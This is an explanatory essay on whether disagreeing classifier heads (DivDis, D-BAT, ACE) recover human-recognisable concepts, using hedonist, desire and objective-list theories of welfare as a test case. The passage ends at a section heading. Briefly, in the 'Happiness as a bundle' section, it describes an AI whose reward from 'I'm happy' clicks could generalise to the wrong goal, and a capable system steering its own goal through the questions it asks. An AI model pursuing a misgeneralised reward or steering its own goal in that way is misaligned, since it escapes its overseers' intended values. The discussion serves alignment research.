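# Do Disagreeing Classifiers Find Distinctions That People Recognize? The Case of Human Welfare

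## What disagreeing heads are, and three theories of welfare they might match

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and not spam, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from examples that people have labelled. More than one rule usually fits those examples, so two networks can agree on every item in a training set but learn different rules and give opposite answers about an unfamiliar case. Since 2022, researchers have published methods that deliberately produce such classifiers, hoping the classifiers' disagreements will show people a choice that the labels left open.

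People would not necessarily recognize the choice between two rules. The rules can differ over something that matters to someone, such as whether to sort photographs by the animal or by the grass behind it, or over a statistical quirk of the data that means nothing to anyone. Human welfare is a demanding test. Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" for what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they have long disagreed about whether that is pleasure, getting what one wants, or having things such as knowledge and love that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. In ordinary lives the three usually occur together, so labels on ordinary lives may not distinguish them. The question is whether classifiers that fit such labels, but disagree about stranger lives, disagree in the same ways as the philosophers.

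### One set of labels, several rules

Suppose a researcher collects five thousand life stories of a few sentences each, and readers label every one "going well" or "going badly". They label this one "going well": "Ana wanted to be a nurse. She trained, loved the ward and came home each night to old friends." They label this one "going badly": "Tom hoped to keep the farm. He lost it, fell out with his brother and spent his last winters ill and alone." In this collection, everyone who enjoys life also gets what they want and has friends, knowledge and useful work. Everyone who suffers fails to get what they want and has no friends, knowledge or useful work.

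These stories are the *source data*, which are the labelled examples. A second set of stories, the *target data*, has no labels and describes more unusual lives. The researcher trains one network with several *heads* on both sets. The shared body of the network turns a story into a list of numbers, and each head turns those numbers into an answer. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this arrangement. It trains every head to reproduce the source labels and adds a term to the training objective that encourages the heads to give different answers on the target data. In its example, the source photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head can sort them by animal and another by background, both without error, but the two heads will disagree about a photograph of a cow in the desert.

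The heads must be pushed to disagree because ordinary training does not explore other rules that fit the training data. A network's *inductive bias* is the tendency of its architecture and training method to prefer some of these rules over others, usually those that use simple, conspicuous features. According to Lee and colleagues, even separately trained networks tend to share this bias.

*Underspecification* is the condition in which the source data fit several rules that differ on other cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) documented it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They showed that networks with the same design, data and test accuracy could behave quite differently under harder tests when only an arbitrary choice changed, such as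 the random seed that sets a network's starting values. They separate this from the more familiar fault of training data that favour the wrong rule. For example, a skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn on the lesions they judged cancerous. The life stories don't have this fault. Their labels are all correct, and the three ideas of welfare score equally well because the stories lack the information that would decide between them.

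The concepts give the same answer on every source example, which makes this a case of *complete correlation*. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, stress how much difference this makes. If even a few source stories showed a contented idler whose life readers had marked as going badly, a training method could give those stories extra weight, but under complete correlation there are no such stories.

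### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

The usual division of theories of welfare goes back to *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, describes it as a mini-essay "that has taken on a life of its own". According to *hedonism*, welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to *desire-satisfaction theory* (Parfit writes "desire-fulfilment"), it consists in getting what one wants. According to *objective-list theory*, some things are good or bad for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Parfit's candidates for good things include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of beauty, and his candidates for bad things include betrayal, deception, and the loss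 of liberty or dignity.

Each theory has versions that give different verdicts, so anyone checking a head against "the desire theory" has to say which version they mean. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. If every satisfied desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. So he turns to a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Versions of this theory also differ in how they add up those desires. Suppose someone gives you a lifetime's supply of a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves you each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. If we add up satisfied desires one by one, the addiction has improved your life. Parfit prefers to count "global" preferences, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it,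 and by that measure the addiction has not improved your life.

Hedonism has a similar problem. Parfit doubts that quenching a thirst, hearing music and solving a problem have any distinctive feeling in common. A version he calls Preference-Hedonism avoids this problem by counting an experience as pleasant to the degree that the person wants it while having it. This version differs from desire theory only over desires about things a person cannot detect from her own experience, such as whether her friends are deceiving her.

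A *reading* is one human interpretation of a label, and three simple readings are enough for the life stories. On the pleasure reading, a life goes well if it contains much more enjoyment than suffering, in the everyday sense of both words. On the desire reading, it goes well if the person gets what they most want for that life, whether or not they know it. On the objective reading, it goes well if it contains a good share of the good things on Parfit's list and none of the worst bad things.

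### Six ways to disagree

Three yes/no readings can combine in 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 ways. All three agree in two of these combinations, as they do about Ana and Tom. They disagree in the other six, and there is a story for each of those six.

| Pleasure | Desire | Objective goods | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| well | badly | badly | Marcus dreamed of writing a great novel. Doctors secretly connected him to a machine that gave him the experience of writing one. He spent forty delighted years in a tank and wrote nothing. |
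| badly | well | badly | Colin wanted to count the blades of grass on lawns, and that is how he spent his life. The counting bored him and made his back ache. |
| badly | badly | well | Ruth longed to dance. Her family pushed her into medicine. She developed a vaccine and raised two loving children, and she was miserable throughout. |
| well | well | badly | Dee wanted sunshine, sweets and game shows. She had them every day and loved every hour. She learned nothing and had no friends. |
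| well | badly | well | Pavel's one ambition was the concert stage, and no hall ever booked him. He taught village children, learned six languages and laughed most days, but he would have traded it all. |
| badly | well | well | An old doctor, dying in pain, wanted a clear head more than relief. He refused the drugs and finished important work in torment. |

Marcus uses the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 as an objection to hedonism. Colin is John Rawls's grass counter. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do great things in applied mathematics but prefers to go on counting. The old doctor is Freud, in a case Parfit takes from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria.

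Small changes of detail move a story from one row to another. If Marcus had asked for the machine and cared only about how his life felt, his desire would be satisfied and he would belong with Dee. Colin would belong there too if he enjoyed the counting, which Parfit's version leaves open. On Preference-Hedonism, Freud's last months were good because he preferred that state of mind. A head that classified the old doctor's life as going well could therefore still match a kind of hedonism.

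The *disagreement set* contains the target stories on which at least two heads give different answers. The *disagreement rate* of two concepts is the share of target data on which they differ; Daniels and colleagues call it the mix rate. If a target pile had 1,000 stories, 700 of them ordinary and 50 from each row of the table, three heads that followed the three readings would have a disagreement set of 300 stories. Any two readings agree on two rows and differ on four, so each pair would have a disagreement rate of 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent.

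Other rules fit the labels too. Ana's story contains the word "wanted" and Tom's does not. If the same pattern holds across all five thousand source stories, then "a life goes well if its story contains 'wanted'" fits every label, even though it concerns only vocabulary. In the table, the word appears only in the stories of Colin, Dee and the old doctor, the three lives that go well on the desire reading. A head that responded to the word alone would therefore give the desire theorist's answer in all six rows. To distinguish it from a head that tracks desire, we would have to change the wording, for example to "Colin longed to count the blades of grass". Adding this nuisance rule to the three readings raises the number of ways to disagree to 2<sup>4</sup> − 2 = 14.

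Such additions have no natural end. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2025 paper, illustrated this in an interview with Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, using pictures of one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but that is a human judgment. Each stroke, such as the upper left curve of a zero, is enough to sort the pictures, so there are hundreds of usable features. Armstrong argued that the unlabelled data determine which ones are useful. If those pictures often show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits give conflicting labels. If they mix half of one digit with half of another, different features conflict.

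This is awkward for the welfare question, because a target pile of ordinary lives gives heads no reason to split over pleasure and desire. A philosopher can add cases that do, like experience machines and grass counters, but then the distinction comes partly from whoever wrote the cases.

### Happiness as a bundle

Armstrong's interest in this comes from his argument in *Reward splintering for AI design* that most descriptive labels name collections of correlated features, with no fundamental thing underneath. "Happiness" covers a feeling of contentment, genuine smiles, certain brain chemicals, and a tendency to answer "I am happy" in surveys. People who use the word also tacitly assume a living creature with a continuous memory and identity. These features don't always occur together. A person with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling. Someone who can't form new memories is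 harder to classify, and a program that prints "I am happy" forever is either harder still or clearly not happy.

He calls it *model splintering* when the correlated features stop occurring together and the label no longer applies cleanly. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always followed. Heart surgery broke this correlation, and the definition came to depend on the brain instead. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to cases where the correlation fails, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

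The stakes are higher with a value word than with a descriptive one. Armstrong points out that if we decide a person who forms no new memories lacks "true happiness", a system built to promote happiness may sacrifice that person's contentment for other goals. He illustrates the mechanism with an AI whose reward depends on people clicking "I'm happy with that interaction". In the training data, clicks and smiles nearly always occur together, so the reward could stand for either. But when a smiling customer leaves without clicking, or a bored one clicks at random, the AI would act differently depending on which of the two it pursued.

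Armstrong proposes that the system generate the rival extrapolations and ask a person about the cases that best distinguish them. When no answer is available, it should act cautiously, on a mixture of the extrapolations that does reasonably well according to each of them. He warns that a capable system might predict the answer to each question, and so come close to choosing its own goal by choosing what to ask.

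Filan raised a different difficulty, which is that any concept can be extended in perverse ways. For example, someone might want a high bank balance only until the Bitcoin ledger reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Past data fit this wish as well as they fit the normal one. Armstrong agreed that the number of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing, but replied that the number of acceptable ones is not. If nothing in a person's behaviour suggests that such a reversal is coming, it deserves no more weight than a similar reversal would get in science. This is a sensible policy for people, but it doesn't show that a training method will follow it, since a network may be unable to judge that two cases have no relevant difference. The hope of finding pleasure, desire and objective goods among the heads depends on whether the data or the inductive bias supplies that judgment.

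### What would count as a match

When a researcher trains several heads on the life stories and makes them disagree, the heads may match individual readings of welfare, blends of readings, or nothing that people recognize.

There are far more mixtures than pure theories. The source labels fix a rule's answer for only two of the eight combinations, the ones where all three readings agree. The other six answers are free, so 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 rules use only the three readings and fit every source label. Three are the pure theories and 61 are mixtures. Some mixtures are respectable. Parfit closes his essay with a composite view on which knowledge, love and rational activity have no value without pleasure in them, and most pleasure has no value without such an object. If this view is simplified to "pleasure and objective goods together", Pavel's is the only one of the six lives that goes well.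 Other mixtures are bizarre, such as "going well if exactly one of the three conditions holds, or all three". Daniels and colleagues worry about a similar problem, which they call concept interpolation, and they designed their method to discourage it. They also concede that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features as long as they fit the source data.

A *match* must therefore be more than a resemblance that someone notices. A head matches a reading if its answers agree with that reading on new disagreement cases, if the agreement holds across training runs and rewordings, and if people who know only the reading can predict the head's answers.

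New cases matter because a handful of old ones prove little. A head that answered the six rows at random would match one of the three theories (hedonism, desire theory or objective-list theory) on all six with probability 3/64, just under 5 per cent. With twenty such heads, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 62 per cent. Real heads don't answer at random, but the risk of chance matches is why each row needs many stories. The results also need reporting row by row. A head that always followed the majority of the three theories would agree with each of them in four rows out of six, and a single score of 67 per cent for "hedonism" would hide that it was following the majority.

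Several training runs are needed because of what D'Amour and colleagues found about random seeds. If one seed produces a hedonist head and the next produces a completely different split, the hedonist head came from luck rather than from the labels and the method. Rewording the stories catches rules like the one about "wanted". Testing whether people can predict a head's outputs guards against explanations made up afterwards. Someone who hears "this head goes by pleasure" should be able to say in advance what it will output for a story she has not seen scored.

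Even a perfect match between a head and a theory would show only that their verdicts agree. Parfit notes that an objective-list theorist might claim that anyone who knew all the facts would want exactly the things on the list. The objective-list theory and the informed-desire theory would then agree about every life but explain their verdicts differently. On the desire theory, deception is bad for us because we don't want it, while on the list theory, we don't want it because it is bad for us. No collection of stories could show which explanation a head had learned. The plain desire theory avoids this problem because it counts what people actually want, however ill-informed they are. Surveys would be needed to find out whether ordinary people draw any of these distinctions when they judge a life.

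### Disagreement without a name

Heads can be useful even when nobody can say what any of them has learned. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a way to detect harmful changes in the kind of input a system receives, using classifiers that fit known data while disagreeing as much as possible on new samples. If the classifiers can disagree much more on the new samples than on fresh samples of the old kind, the original labels did not determine how to classify the new ones. This warning is just as good when the disagreement follows a pattern that people have no name for.

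Choosing a head does not require a name either. Lee and colleagues rank the target examples by how far the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label a few at the top, and keep the head that best matches those labels. With two heads they normally used 16 labels, though one was sometimes enough. In the life stories, a person who marks Marcus as going badly has ruled out a pleasure head, and her label for Colin then decides between the desire and objective-goods heads. But if she marks Colin as going well, her labels fit both the desire head and a head that relies on the word "wanted". She may well end up with the second, which will fail on a life story that uses "longed" instead.

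## What the mathematics guarantees about disagreeing heads

A training method makes a number, the *loss*, as small as it can. We can check from its formula whether three heads that followed the pleasure, desire and objective readings would reach the lowest value, and whether other heads would do just as well. For each of the three main published methods, the right heads reach the minimum under certain conditions, but there is no guarantee that only they do.

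### Three ways to reward disagreement

Two heads can disagree about every target example while using the same feature, if each always gives the opposite answer to the other. For example, if one head labels every pleasant life good and the other labels every pleasant life bad, the pair has found only one distinction. For this reason, Lee and colleagues decided that their method, DivDis (short for *Diversify and Disambiguate*), would not use the obvious approach of rewarding heads whenever their answers differ.

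So DivDis pushes each pair of heads towards statistical independence, meaning that one head's answer to a target story gives no clue to the other's. The measure of dependence is *mutual information*:

MI = Σ p(a, b) · log<sub>2</sub> [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target stories to which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*, p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone, and the sum runs over the four combinations of "well" and "badly". Suppose each head answers "well" half the time. Mutual information is then 1 bit if the heads always agree, 0 if they agree on half the stories in the balanced way that independence requires, and 1 bit again if they never agree. The loss for the whole network is

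Σ L(f<sub>i</sub>) + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ MI(f<sub>i</sub>, f<sub>j</sub>) + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ R(f<sub>i</sub>)

L is a head's error on the source labels. R is an optional term that keeps each head's share of "well" answers near a chosen value, such as the share in the source data. Without R, a head could answer "well" for every target story, since a constant answer is statistically independent of every other head's answers. The two λs set how much each term counts.

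Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reached a different objective by thinking about the worst case. Suppose some unknown right rule fits the source labels. The first head's error on the target data can't be larger than its disagreement with whichever source-fitting rule differs from it most. They therefore train a second head to be that most distant rule. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first head in the ordinary way, freezes it, and then trains the second to minimize

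L(h<sub>2</sub>) + α Σ −log [ p<sub>1</sub>(well) · p<sub>2</sub>(badly) + p<sub>1</sub>(badly) · p<sub>2</sub>(well) ]

The bracket is the probability that the two heads would give different answers to a target story if each head's answer were drawn at random from its own probabilities. If both heads assign a 90 per cent probability to a life going well, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty (using natural logarithms) is about 1.7. If the second head instead assigns 90 per cent to the life going badly, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.2. If both heads assign 100 per cent to the same answer, the bracket is 0 and the penalty is infinite.

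Pagliardini and colleagues train the two heads in turn because they found training them together unstable. This makes the second head depend heavily on the first. Daniels and colleagues point out that if a network does not strongly favor one concept, the first head may learn a boundary that runs between the concepts, and the second then learns to disagree with a mixture of them.

Their own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), asks for disagreement on only part of the target data. With two heads, training repeats these steps for every batch of examples:

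1. For each target story, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the chance that the first answers "badly" and the second "well". Do the same for the reverse.
2. Pick the *k* stories with the highest chance of the first pattern, and the *k* with the highest chance of the second. The researcher sets *k* through a lower bound on how often the concepts disagree.
3. Treat the pattern as if it were the correct pair of labels for those stories, and train both heads on them in the ordinary way.

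The remaining target stories add nothing to this part of the loss. Daniels and colleagues raise the lower bound gradually from zero, so the heads first disagree about the few stories where they already differ most, and then about others. The method therefore amplifies whatever small difference the heads begin with. If that difference is over the word "wanted", the early rounds will strengthen it just as they would strengthen a difference over desire.

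### The disagreement rate that each method assumes

Daniels and colleagues examine whether two heads that reproduced the true concepts perfectly would reach the lowest possible loss on each objective. In statistics, an objective with this property is called *proper*. They prove that, for two concepts, whether an objective is proper depends on the disagreement rate.

DivDis requires the concepts to be independent on the target data. If a share *a* of target lives goes well according to one concept and a share *b* according to the other, independent concepts disagree at a rate of a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). That is 50 per cent when both shares are one half, but 18 per cent when both are nine tenths. D-BAT requires the concepts to disagree about every target example. ACE allows any rate, provided that each direction of disagreement is at least as common as the lower bound the researcher chose for it.

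In the previous section's pile of 1,000 life stories, the pleasure and desire readings differ on 200, with 100 in each direction. The example assumes that half of the 700 ordinary lives go well, so each reading splits the pile evenly.

| Method | What it rewards on target data | Disagreement rate it assumes | Penalty for heads that follow pleasure and desire exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent answers | 50 per cent, if each concept splits the data evenly | 0.28 bits |
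| D-BAT | Different answers everywhere | 100 per cent | Infinite |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on the likeliest examples | Anything at or above the lower bound | Zero, if the bound is at most 10 per cent in each direction |

DivDis scores two heads best when they disagree about 500 stories, 300 more than the readings do. The source labels limit this disagreement, because the heads must agree on source stories and ordinary target stories look like them. But the labels no longer limit it if anything else distinguishes source stories from target stories. If the target stories are longer, for example, a head can follow the labels on short stories and do something else on long ones. ACE has the same problem if the researcher sets the bound too high. A bound of 25 per cent in each direction also requires 300 disagreements that cannot come from the difference between pleasure and desire.

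With all three readings there are six patterns of disagreement, each covering 50 stories, so three ideal ACE heads get zero loss with a bound of up to 5 per cent per pattern. Nobody would know these rates in advance for a real collection of life stories, because they depend on the answers the researcher is trying to discover. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out examples, though they used the true answers to choose their cut-off for "noticeably".

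Being proper is also a weak property. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training with no disagreement term is trivially proper, because two heads that follow the true concepts fit the source labels perfectly. Two identical heads can also fit those labels perfectly.

### A diagonal rule

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, analysed a simple two-dimensional example. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data unlike the training data. The inputs are points in a square, and the only possible rules are straight lines through its centre. The example is abstract, but its two axes can stand for two ideas of welfare.

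Each life's position in the square shows how much the person enjoys it (left to right) and how frustrated their desires are (bottom to top). Lives in the right half go well on the pleasure reading, and lives in the bottom half go well on the desire reading. The source data cover two quarters of the square. Lives in the bottom right, where people enjoy life and get what they want, are labeled "well". Lives in the top left, where people suffer and don't get what they want, are labeled "badly". Both readings fit all of these labels, but they disagree about lives in the top right, such as Pavel's and Marcus's, and in the bottom left, such as Colin's and the old doctor's.

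Benoit and colleagues assume that the first head has learned one of the two rules, here the desire rule, and ask what a second head will learn when DivDis trains it afterwards. Suppose the target data come only from the two conflicting quarters, so that the rules disagree about every target life. The pleasure rule is then the exact opposite of the desire rule on these data, so their mutual information is at its maximum and DivDis penalizes the pair heavily. This happens even though such data might seem ideal for finding the pleasure rule.

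The second head learns the diagonal from bottom left to top right, which counts a life as going well if its enjoyment exceeds its frustration. This rule fits every source label. The diagonal cuts each conflicting quarter in half, so the two heads are independent, and the second head agrees with the desire rule on exactly half the target lives and with the pleasure rule on the other half. A researcher who scored this head against either rule would get 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

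As lives on which the readings agree enter the target data, the line turns towards the pleasure rule. If *r* is the share of target lives on which the readings agree, then for *r* between 0 and one half Benoit and colleagues give its angle from the horizontal as

β = 90° − arctan [ (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) ]

When *r* is 0, the angle is 45 degrees. When *r* is one quarter, it is about 56 degrees, and the head still gives the wrong pleasure verdict on a quarter of the target lives. When *r* is one half, the line is vertical and the second head is exactly the pleasure rule. These proofs cover only the version of DivDis that trains heads one after another. Benoit and colleagues ran the example on a computer for the usual version, which trains the heads together, and found the same results at the two extremes. This version recovered both rules when the readings disagreed half the time and missed the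 true rule when they always disagreed.

People could describe the diagonal rule, and some might defend it as a theory of welfare, but it isn't one of the two concepts in the example. DivDis finds it because of a fact about the target data that has no bearing on what welfare is. Lee and colleagues trained twenty heads on a similar square and found that together they spanned the straight lines consistent with the labels, though only the two lines at the ends of that range are pure concepts.

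The other half of Benoit and colleagues' proposition concerns D-BAT. When the readings always disagree on target data, D-BAT's second head is the pleasure rule, as hoped. When they disagree half the time, the proposition gives the second head as the desire rule reversed, so that frustrated people have good lives and satisfied people bad ones. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix proof that this rule gets every source label wrong, and they explain why D-BAT still selects it. The example assumes heads that are always completely certain, so a single agreement on target data incurs an infinite penalty, which no number of errors on source data can outweigh.

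This half of the result is therefore about a badly balanced loss. The upside-down rule doesn't fit the labels, so it isn't a rival reading of them. If we required the second head to fit the labels and then counted its disagreements with the first, the pleasure rule would score highest at both rates, since it differs from the desire rule everywhere that a rule fitting the source labels can. Real heads' predictions are never completely certain, and how far the second head departs from the labels depends on the weight α. In the experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's second line turned gradually from the correct rule towards the upside-down one. When Benoit and colleagues used a small neural network instead of straight lines, D-BAT again misclassified source points at disagreement rates of 75 and 50 per cent.

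### Many different heads, all at chance

In the square, the only candidates are straight lines. A neural network is far more flexible and can in principle fit all the source labels while giving any answers to the target stories. Twenty unlabelled stories allow 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 patterns of "well" and "badly". Very few of these resemble a reading of welfare. Even if we accept any pattern that differs from one of the three readings on no more than two stories, at most 3 × (1 + 20 + 190) = 633 patterns qualify, or about six in ten thousand.

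Forcing heads apart does not guarantee that they will spread evenly through this space, or that one will eventually land near each reading. Benoit and colleagues prove this in their second proposition. For any true rule and *n* target examples, there can be 2*n* − 1 heads such that every two of them agree on at most half the examples, but none agrees with the true rule on more than half.

Four stories are enough to see how. Suppose the pleasure reading is the true rule. Its answers for Marcus, Colin, Ruth and Dee are well, badly, badly, well. Here are seven other heads:

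| Head | Marcus | Colin | Ruth | Dee | Correct by the pleasure reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | well | well | badly | badly | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | well | badly | well | badly | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | well | well | well | well | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | badly | well | well | badly | 0 of 4 |
| 5 | badly | badly | well | well | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | badly | well | badly | well | 2 of 4 |
| 7 | badly | badly | badly | badly | 2 of 4 |

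Any two of the seven differ on at least two stories. The collection is therefore excellent by the standard of pairwise disagreement, but none of the seven is useful to a hedonist.

The patterns in the general proof come from the Hadamard code, which engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages. The code contains 2*n* strings of length *n*, and any two of them differ in at least half their places. If the true rule is one of these strings, the other 2*n* − 1 are the heads. Otherwise, we can choose any string in the code and flip, in every string, the places where the chosen one differs from the true rule. The chosen string then becomes the true rule, and the distances between strings stay the same because every string is flipped in the same places.

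The proposition as printed is slightly too general, since such codes don't exist for every *n*. Three examples would require six strings that all differ from one another in at least two places, but at most four such strings exist. For twenty examples the code does exist, and it gives 39 heads that all score no better than chance, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the examples.

A head that scores at chance against one reading of welfare isn't necessarily meaningless. Head 6 in the table gives exactly the desire reading's answers, so a collection that is useless to a hedonist may still contain a head that a desire theorist would recognize. The proposition also shows only that such collections exist. Training doesn't pick patterns at random from a million, and a network would have trouble learning most of them because they give similar stories unrelated answers.

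Benoit and colleagues conclude that diversity must be combined with a bias towards the right kind of rule, which has to come from the network's architecture and earlier training. They also found, using a measure called the agreement score, that the heads DivDis and D-BAT produce follow the network's inductive bias. Whether the heads match human readings therefore depends on whether that bias resembles ours.

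### Reasons to expect human concepts

Daniels and colleagues give one reason why it might. Training a head on its own confident answers pushes its boundary away from regions dense with examples, because a boundary there would leave many examples close to it, where the head's confidence is low. If the boundaries of human concepts also lie in sparse regions, ACE should find those concepts rather than mixtures of them.

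This assumption doesn't rule out the diagonal when lives are spread evenly across the square, because there is no sparse region and the lives are no denser along the diagonal than along nearby lines. In their own tests, Daniels and colleagues instead gathered the points into four tight clusters, one in the middle of each quarter. The horizontal and vertical lines then run through empty space, but the diagonal cuts two of the clusters in half, so a method that avoids dense regions will reject it.

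Lives probably don't form clusters like this. People enjoy their lives to varying degrees and get some but not all of what they want. A realistic collection would look more like the evenly filled square, perhaps with a thick band from top left to bottom right. The philosophers' cases are much closer to four clusters because philosophers deliberately made them extreme. Sharp boundaries also favour some concepts that nobody cares about. A story either contains the word "wanted" or it doesn't, so the vocabulary rule has a cleaner gap than the desire rule.

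To support the assumption, Daniels and colleagues appeal to the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others. Someone predicting how a balloon will behave needs the temperature and pressure of its gas but can ignore the paths of the individual molecules. Any system that learns to predict balloons, whether a physicist or a neural network, will predict better with those two quantities. If this is true of most everyday concepts, networks and people should end up with many of the same ones.

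They also cite the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each. Huh and colleagues argue that these patterns of similarity grow more alike as networks become larger and more capable, even when one network is trained on pictures and the other on text. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data.

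If both hypotheses are right, a network trained on a large amount of text would represent pleasure and desire, because both help to predict what people do and say. A head can use only concepts that the network represents, so this is necessary for a head to use either one. But a head can also combine these concepts, and the diagonal rule uses only pleasure and desire. The hypotheses also give less support to objective-list theory than to its rivals. Knowledge and love may each be natural summaries, but philosophers list them together because both are good for people, and it isn't clear that this grouping helps with prediction.

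Mathematicians have proved stronger results about *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if the data determine its hidden factors, apart from harmless changes such as renaming them. In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a network can recover the factors behind its data if it is also given an additional variable, such as the time or place each example came from. The factors must be independent of one another within each time or place, and their distributions must differ enough across times or places. For three factors that change in both average and spread, the theorem requires at least seven times or places. Life stories from seven countries might qualify if pleasure, satisfied desire and objective goods varied independently within each country. In the source stories these three are completely correlated, so the theorem doesn't apply.

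A 2024 result by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues is closer to ordinary classification. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network trained only to predict labels recovers the true factors up to a linear transformation. The theorem requires more label classes than hidden factors, a condition the life stories fail because they have two classes and at least three factors. "Up to a linear transformation" means that the network may store sums and differences of the factors instead of the factors themselves, such as pleasure plus desire in one place and pleasure minus desire in another. Some head could still read off pleasure from these, but nothing in the theorem implies that a head is more likely to read off pleasure than the sum.

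### Two theorems against finding concepts for free

Francesco Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 why conditions like these are unavoidable. They studied *disentanglement*, the attempt to make a network separate the factors behind its data without labels for those factors. They proved that if the factors are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them together completely without changing the data.

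Suppose pleasure and satisfied desire are independent across people and each follows the same bell curve, centered at zero. Then their scaled sum, (pleasure + desire)/√2, and scaled difference, (pleasure − desire)/√2, are also independent and follow that same curve. A world built from the new pair can produce the same stories as a world built from the old one, so no number of stories can show which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues concluded that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without some assumption about the data or the network.

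Heads also have the source labels, which the theorem leaves out, and these labels rule out some of the scrambled factors. A head that classified lives by pleasure minus satisfied desire would fail on the source stories, because the two rise and fall together there. The labels would not rule out a head that used pleasure plus satisfied desire, which is the same as the diagonal rule if frustration is counted as the opposite of satisfied desire.

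In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe went further with his "ugly duckling theorem", arguing that there is no neutral sense in which two things are more alike than two others. A yes/no property divides the six unusual lives into those that have it and those that lack it, and there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 ways to do so. Marcus and Dee, who both had pleasant lives, match on exactly 32 of these properties: they both have 16 and both lack another 16. The number is also 32 for Marcus and Colin, who have much less in common, and for every other pair. The theorem takes its name from the corollary that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

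We see a resemblance between Marcus and Dee because we give more weight to "enjoyed his or her life" than to "is either Marcus, Ruth or Pavel". The theorem shows that logic doesn't provide this weighting, which doesn't mean the weighting is wrong. Networks weight properties too, through their architecture and training. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a network's weighting agrees with ours, so only experiments can show how close the two are.

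### Choosing the relevant concept

Armstrong now doubts that current systems have the right weights. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a post of 31 August, Armstrong (2026) makes a practical case for building an explicit ability to extend human values into AI systems. In the same series, he proposes that people handle an unfamiliar case by noticing that it doesn't fit, picking out the concepts that matter to it, and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. He considers language models good at weighing concepts, since they can draw on the whole of philosophy. But he thinks they lack the ability to judge which concepts are central, which people do largely by instinct and can't fully explain.

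He illustrates this with the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong retold it to the language model Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken. In his version, a man grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale and rather stupid individual isn't human. The model identified the similarity to the Plato story but concluded that the individual was human, and did not raise the possibility that it was a chicken. This is weak evidence for his claim, because it is a single prompt, Armstrong concedes that its wording was intentionally misleading, and many human readers would probably make the same mistake.

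His argument about values is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good current models are. A system with a bad concept of temperature will make bad predictions, and correcting those errors will improve the concept. No measurement corrects a bad concept of welfare in the same way. A head that follows the diagonal rule makes no error that the source labels or the unlabelled stories could reveal. Natural abstraction relies on the pressure to predict, and that pressure is missing when a head has to settle on one reading of "going well".

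A person who resolves the disagreement by labelling a few disputed stories can choose only among the heads that training has produced. If none of them follows the rule she has in mind, she will end up with the nearest substitute. Benoit and colleagues therefore call the training of the heads the critical stage.

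## Experiments with two known concepts built into the data

Experimenters can most easily check whether training has produced the head someone wants when they know in advance what that head should do. They pick two everyday concepts, such as the kind of bird in a photograph and the kind of scenery behind it. They choose source data in which the two always coincide and target data in which they sometimes conflict. Training uses only the source labels and the unlabelled target examples. The experimenters know the true value of both *built-in concepts* for every test example, and after training they score each head against both.

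The same design would work for life stories. Judges could mark each story for pleasure and for satisfied desire, and the researcher could hide those marks until grading the heads. The experiments below use much simpler concepts, most of them visible in a picture.

### Six pairs of concepts

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets, each with its own pair of concepts.

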